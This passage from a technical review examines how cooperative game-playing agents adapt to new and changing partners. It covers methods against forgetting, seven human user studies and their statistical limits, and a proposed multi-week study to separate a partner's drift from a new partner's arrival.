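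C* is the best possible score with that partner, which the study set to 25. In one group of partners, an agent trained with off-belief learning, a leading method for zero-shot coordination, scored 24 when paired with itself and between 0 and 9 with the four others. Agents typically needed millions of games to adapt well, and still needed at least thousands after careful tuning. In most cases, plain independent Q-learning adapted as quickly as off-belief learning, so being good with strangers at first did not make an agent a faster learner.

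### Less forgetting can mean less learning

Two years earlier, *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Lifelong Hanabi, in which an agent trains with a sequence of fixed partners. The agent and its partners came from a pool of more than 100 agents that could already play the game. The table shows results after the agent trained with five partners it had at first played badly with. Scores run from 0 to 1, and forgetting is the average drop from the agent's best earlier score with each partner. Adam and SGD are standard rules for updating weights, and the agent adapted faster to its current partner with Adam.

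| Training | Score, Adam | Forgetting, Adam | Score, SGD | Forgetting, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner after another, no protection | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Online EWC | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Experience replay | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| All partners at once | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With Adam, online EWC halved forgetting and raised the score, but the score remained well below that from training with all partners at once. Every method forgot less with SGD than with Adam, but SGD scored only 0.50 even with all partners available. The low forgetting therefore partly reflects how little the agent had learned, so forgetting measurements are of little use without the score.

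A few updates with each old partner before the test recovered some of the loss, raising the unprotected Adam agent from 0.39 to 0.52 and online EWC from 0.55 to 0.63. Training in sequence also improved play with unfamiliar partners. An agent trained with replay scored about 16 out of 25 with them, roughly twice its score before the sequence, but its score when paired with itself fell by about 3 points.

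### Choosing the right memory

Macop, from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, does not need to be told which old response suits a partner. It repeatedly generates teammates with whom its agents still play badly, and learns to work with them:

1. It adds a new head and trains it with the new teammates, while a penalty keeps the shared layers close to their earlier versions.
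2. It compares the new head with all the old ones, and keeps it only if it does better than the best of them by a set margin.
3. With unknown teammates, it tries every head for a few games and uses the one that scores highest.

In one pursuit game, Macop generated 28 groups of teammates but needed only 10 heads, since several groups could share one.

Yuan and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed sequence of teammates in four games and measured how returns with earlier teammates changed. In a StarCraft task, returns fell by 1.24 with fine-tuning, 1.02 with EWC, 0.50 with CLEAR and 0.02 with Macop. The ranking was the same in the other three games. EWC helped less here than Online EWC did in *MEAL*, but the games and the versions of EWC differed, so the cause is unclear.

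Over eight scenarios, Macop's average return was 60% higher than that of fine-tuning, but the advantage disappeared when it picked a head at random. To find the right head, Macop tries every one. With ten heads and three games for each, a person would play 30 games before the agent made its choice.

*One by One, Continual Coordinating with Humans via Hyper-Teammate Identification* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Concord, a method designed to recognise the partner instead. The agent trains with partners who arrive one at a time. A recognition module produces a description of the current partner, and a hypernetwork (a network that outputs the weights of another network) turns that description into a policy. Guan and colleagues report that Concord did better than several other methods with both simulated people and real participants.

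### When the old partner comes back different

All these methods preserve a response to the partner as they were, so even a perfectly preserved response can be wrong if the partner has since drifted.

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the agent's estimate of a familiar person's habit has an expected squared error of about 0.095 after an observation. Suppose the person then leaves and their habit keeps drifting at the same rate, adding 0.01 to the error for every missed interaction. After 20 missed interactions, the error is about 0.3, and the agent should give the first new observation 23% of the weight instead of 10%. After about 90, the error reaches 1, the same as for a stranger. An agent should therefore trust its memory less the longer the person has been away, but a saved head contains no measure of its age.

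Each remedy for forgetting has a different problem when a partner's strategy drifts. EWC pulls the weights towards a response that may be out of date. Replay keeps training the agent on the person's old behaviour. Macop never changes a head after training it, so it has to add another when the person changes enough. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off in methods that freeze parts of a network. These methods retain earlier learning well but can't revise the frozen parts later.

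Knowing who has returned can even mislead the agent. If Anna used to keep left but now keeps right, her login still selects the head that keeps left. Macop would use trial games to pick whichever head works now, perhaps one it learned with Ben. An agent could combine the two methods by starting with Anna's head and checking whether it still works.

None of the experiments described here tests a partner who leaves, changes and comes back. The partners in *MEAL*, both Hanabi studies and Macop's tests were fixed, and in Parekh and Losey's test of RILI the first five partners came back unchanged. Nekoei and colleagues wrote in 2021 that preliminary experiments with partners who learn were "extremely difficult for current methods". *COOPERA* comes closer to the problem, with robots that assist simulated people with psychological traits and long-term intentions over various timescales.

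## Do these agents adapt to real people?

The experiments on forgetting used simulated partners, most of which never changed. Seven user studies have tested six of the adaptive methods with people, who do change. These studies mostly measured how well the agent played on average, rather than whether it improved as it got to know one person, recovered when a strategy or a partner changed, or kept up with slow drift.

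| Study | People | Play with each agent | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RILI, tag | 22 | About 680 rounds | LILI | 37% more catches |
| RILI, towers | 11 | 30 rounds | LILI | More matching blocks for 10 of 11 people |
| GAMMA | 80 | 60-second games, with a new agent each time | Agents trained on the same pools or on human data | Higher scores in most comparisons |
| CBPR | 25 | Two games | Self-play and two other trained agents | Significantly higher in 9 of 12 comparisons |
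| TALENTS | 119 recruited | One four-minute game | GAMMA and a single best response | Higher score than both (p < .05) |
| CooT | 36 | Eight 40-second games | HSP, MEP and imitation without history | Return of 63.5, against 53.0 for the next best |
| NestRL | 25 | Ten 40-second games | PACE | 79.6% of dishes delivered, against 52.0% (p = .024) |

All but the first two studies used versions of Overcooked. MEP, like HSP, trains one policy with a varied pool of partners.

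### Better average play

In the GAMMA study, Liang and colleagues changed the agent after every game and randomised the order, so people's practice did not favour any one agent. GAMMA clearly led in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it scored 81 and an agent trained directly on the same MEP pool scored 76, but the difference was not significant (p = .64).

The best version of GAMMA also used recorded human games. In Counter Circuit it scored 91, compared with 76 for the best agent trained without GAMMA (p = .0001). In Multi-strategy Counter it scored 93, compared with 85 for an agent trained with a simple model of human play (p = .43). These are gains of 20% and 9%, but the paper's text reports 60% and 43%, which do not match its table of results.

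The CBPR study was much smaller. Wang and colleagues divided 25 volunteers among four kitchens, about six in each. Nearly all were new to the game and had at least five practice rounds. The statistical tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for CBPR.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes the largest study. Each person played in one of three kitchens, partnering in turn with TALENTS, GAMMA and a single best-response agent. The agents can act ten times a second but people only three or four, so the researchers slowed the agents down. The type of agent had a significant effect on team scores (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). People rated TALENTS above the single best-response agent for fluency and trust, but not significantly above GAMMA.

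The researchers removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging from the tests' degrees of freedom, about 86 of the 119 recruits remained in the score analysis and about 64 in the rating analysis. This filtering is normal in online studies, but it could bias the comparison if some people became inactive because their agent was frustrating.

In the CooT study, Wang and colleagues had 36 people play in Coordination Ring, and half of them chose CooT as the best of the four agents. This preference is clear, because if people had chosen at random, a particular agent would have received 18 or more votes only about once in a thousand studies. CooT also scored 10.5 points higher than MEP, the next best agent, but that gap could easily be chance if the reported spreads (±9.5 for CooT and ±5.1 for MEP) are standard errors.

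A fixed policy that suits most people can score well, so a high average score doesn't show that an agent adapted. A direct test would compare the agent with a copy of itself that can't adapt. The TALENTS researchers built such a copy by removing the sharing step that lets old evidence fade, but they tested it only with simulated partners. For CooT, the natural control would be the same network with no record of past games.

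The NestRL study has a similar gap. Biswas and colleagues compared their agent with PACE, which had trained only with fixed partners. People never played with the version of PACE with nested training, so the study cannot separate the effect of nested training from that of the network.

### Improvement with one person

NestRL provides the best evidence of improvement with a particular person. People played two rounds with each agent, and each round had five 40-second episodes. Within a round, the share of dishes delivered rose with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE. Biswas and colleagues fitted a slope for each person and agent, and the slopes differed significantly between the two agents (t(24) = 2.87, p = .008). People also rated NestRL as more adaptive than PACE (4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale).

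General practice probably doesn't explain the rise in deliveries with NestRL, because people had as much practice with PACE and their deliveries stayed flat. But the rise could still come from people adapting to NestRL. In simulation, NestRL usually committed to a recipe before its partner did. A person who noticed this could learn to wait and follow, and deliveries would then rise even if the agent never changed how it played.

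The instructions also told people that each of the four main rounds had a different AI partner, although there were only two agents. So people had reason to start afresh when they played with the same agent a second time. This suits a study of first encounters, but it would weaken any habits carried over between rounds.

The CooT study was well suited to measuring improvement over successive games, because people played eight games in a row with each agent and could recognise it by its colour. CooT's record holds five games, so it would have been empty in the first game and full from the sixth. But Wang and colleagues report only average returns for these games, and their curves of improvement come from simulated partners.

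In the tower study, the robot had practised for 10,000 rounds with a simulated person who copied it, avoided its last choice or ignored it. Parekh and Losey report that LILI reached for the middle block in 87% of rounds with real people, who chose that block 34% of the time. The middle is the safest choice for a robot that can't predict its partner. RILI varied its choices and matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 participants. If LILI and RILI were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

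The exception was a participant who used different patterns with the two robots. With LILI, this person went through the blocks in order, as the simulated person had sometimes done. With RILI, the person started at the ends and moved inwards, a pattern new to the robot, and RILI did not catch up within thirty rounds. This is only one case, but it fits Parekh and Losey's warning that RILI may react slowly to people unlike those in its training.

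### Switches and new arrivals

Only the tag study had real people replace one another while the agent kept learning. The game was the chase around a circle described earlier, with a person as the hidden target. Both agents started with no experience. Parekh and Losey never reset them or told them when a new participant sat down, so each agent went through 21 unannounced changes of partner over 15,000 rounds. Participants could also change tactics whenever they liked, and some often reversed direction to confuse the agent.

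RILI made more catches than LILI, which suggests that it copes better with this mixture of switches and arrivals. It also influenced where people hid. In the last 1,000 rounds, they chose the half of the circle nearest the agent's starting point more often with RILI than with LILI.

However, the results cover the whole sequence and don't show how many rounds RILI needed after each arrival. Parekh and Losey also limited people to moving a quarter of the way round the circle at a time, because in early trials everyone went to the point opposite the agent. The participants were playing against the agent, which gave them a reason to be unpredictable that a cooperative partner doesn't have.

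The reported statistics make the result look more certain than it is. The test for catches gives Z = −12.8, but with one value per person, Z could not exceed about 4.7 in magnitude for 22 people. The test must therefore have treated individual rounds as independent, which rounds played by the same person are not. There was also only one learner of each kind, so part of the difference could be due to luck in training.

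In the other switch tests described earlier, TALENTS, CooT and CBPR were paired with simulated or scripted partners, not people. The researchers chose when these partners changed, which makes recovery easy to measure. None of these tests covers a person who gives signs before changing plans, or who moves back and forth between two plans for a while, as people may do.

### Slow drift

No study in the table tracked how one person's strategy drifted, and none reports bringing the same people back on another day. In the tower study, Parekh and Losey even suppressed drift by asking people to choose a pattern and keep to it throughout.

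Liang and colleagues came closest to measuring change in people. Team scores rose as people played more games, even though the agents came in random order. About half of the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices, so much of this rise probably came from practice. The rise shows that people changed in less than ten minutes of play. But team scores don't show whether people moved faster, made fewer mistakes or adopted a new strategy, and only a new strategy would necessarily require the agent to respond differently.

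### When the person does the adapting

A team can also score well because the person is making up for a rigid agent. Liang and colleagues note that people can narrow the gap between good and bad agents by doing the task themselves. Similarly, two participants in the tower study copied the robot's last choice. LILI nearly always took the middle block, so they soon took it too, and LILI got its best results with them.

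*Who is Helping Whom?* (AAAI 2026) proposes a measure called constructive interdependence, which captures how much two players rely on each other's actions to reach the shared goal. Suppose two teams in Counter Circuit each deliver four soups. In one, the person passes all twelve onions over the counter and the agent puts them in the pots. In the other, the person carries every onion round the kitchen while the agent stands aside. Both teams get the same score, but only in the first do the players rely on each other. When the researchers paired leading agents with people in Overcooked, interdependence was consistently low, and teams with higher scores did not reliably show more of it.

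Interdependence measures cooperation, which can increase even if the agent doesn't adapt. A person who has learned a rigid agent's habits can put each onion where the agent always looks for one. Handovers would then increase over the session, although only the person had changed.

Asking people whether the agent adapted has a similar weakness. The CooT researchers collected a comment from every participant about each agent and counted those that explicitly described adaptation.

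| Agent | Memory of earlier games | Comments describing adaptation | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | Up to five games | 9 | 13 |
| HSP | None | 5 | 21 |
| MEP | None | 4 | 11 |
| Imitation without history | None | 3 | 19 |

Three people described adaptation in an agent that sees only the current state and so cannot adapt to anyone. One participant thought MEP was learning to use the central counter, although its network did not change and it kept nothing from one game to the next. People probably noticed the teamwork improving and credited the agent for their own learning. CooT received the most comments about adaptation, with nine, but some of those may also reflect the participants' own learning.

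Ratings are still useful for things that scores miss. In Multi-strategy Counter, a version of GAMMA trained only on human data scored lower on average than the simpler agent trained on the same data, but people gave it better ratings. They may have found it less tiring or frustrating to work with.

### How close is the agent to the best possible response?

A low score can be the partner's fault. Best-response proximity corrects for this by dividing the agent's return with a partner by the return of a best response to that partner:

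proximity = return of the agent with partner φ / return of the best response to φ

If an agent earns 40 points with a partner and the best response earns 80, the proximity is 0.5. CooT averaged 0.57 with simulated partners across five kitchens, and HSP averaged 0.44.

The ratio is undefined when the best response earns nothing. This happened with one of the ten test partners in Coordination Ring, and Wang and colleagues left that partner out. The measure also gives weak partners more influence. An agent that delivers one soup for 20 points gets a proximity of 0.5 with a partner whose best response earns 40, but only 0.14 with one whose best response earns 140.

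Nobody knows the best-response score for a real person, which is needed as the denominator. Finding a best response by reinforcement learning would take thousands of games or more, and the person would have to play the same way in all of them. A researcher could train the best response against a model of the person instead, but the result would depend on the model's accuracy. The best response may also change from week to week if the person's strategy drifts. If the person reacts to the agent, the best response has to account for the agent's effect on their later behaviour.

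When each person plays with several agents, a researcher can instead divide each agent's score by the best score that person reached with any of them. This partly corrects for differences in skill between people. That best score is a weaker benchmark because every agent in the study may be far from the best response to that person.

### A study that could separate drift from a new arrival

A study that followed people for several weeks could answer the questions these seven leave open. The five-week study *Out of sync* shows that following people for that long is feasible. One possible design has four parts.

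1. The same people return once a week for eight weeks and play 25 short games each time. That makes 200 games. At the invented drift rate in the earlier corridor example, a person would by then have moved about as far from their earlier self as two strangers typically differ.
2. Most people play 20 of the weekly games with an adaptive agent that keeps its memory from week to week, and five with a non-adaptive control agent. The control agent's network never changes, and its memory is empty at the start of each game. A comparison group plays all 25 games with the control agent.
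3. In some sessions, another participant takes over the controls from a separate room halfway through. In half of these sessions the agent receives a signal that its partner has changed, and in the other half it does not.
4. In the last week, each person plays several games with copies of the adaptive agent that start with different memories.

The five weekly games with the control agent measure the person's own drift. That agent follows the same rule every week, so changes in route, choice of jobs or use of the counter come from the person. The researchers should record these habits separately from speed and score, so that they don't mistake improvement from practice for a new strategy.

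The comparison group shows how much of a team's improvement comes from the people. Suppose a team with the adaptive agent goes from 3 soups per game to 5 over the eight weeks, while a team with the control agent goes from 3 to 4.5. The agent's adaptation added only half a soup, but without the comparison group a researcher might credit it with the whole gain of two soups.

After a partner swap, the number of games until the score returns to normal shows how quickly the agent adjusts to the newcomer. The difference in recovery time between sessions with and without a signal of the swap shows how much of the delay comes from failing to notice the change.

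The last week compares drift and arrival directly.

| Memory at the start of the game | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The same person, previous week | The reference score |
| The same person, first week | How much drift has made old memories misleading |
| Another person, previous week | The cost of treating a newcomer as a familiar partner |
| None | Whether each memory is better or worse than starting afresh |

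If the first-week memory works as well as the recent one, the person has not drifted in a way that matters to the agent. If it works as badly as a memory of a stranger, the agent could treat the person as someone new. All these memories should come from games with the control agent. Otherwise the first-week memory would also contain the adaptive agent's early play, and the comparison would mix changes in the person with changes in the agent.

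The study would need more people than most of the studies in the table had. In the NestRL study, the average difference in deliveries was 0.48 times the standard deviation of that difference across people. A study that measures one such difference per person needs about 36 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 138 if the effect is half as large. If as many people dropped out as TALENTS apparently excluded from its scores, the larger study would have to recruit about 190.
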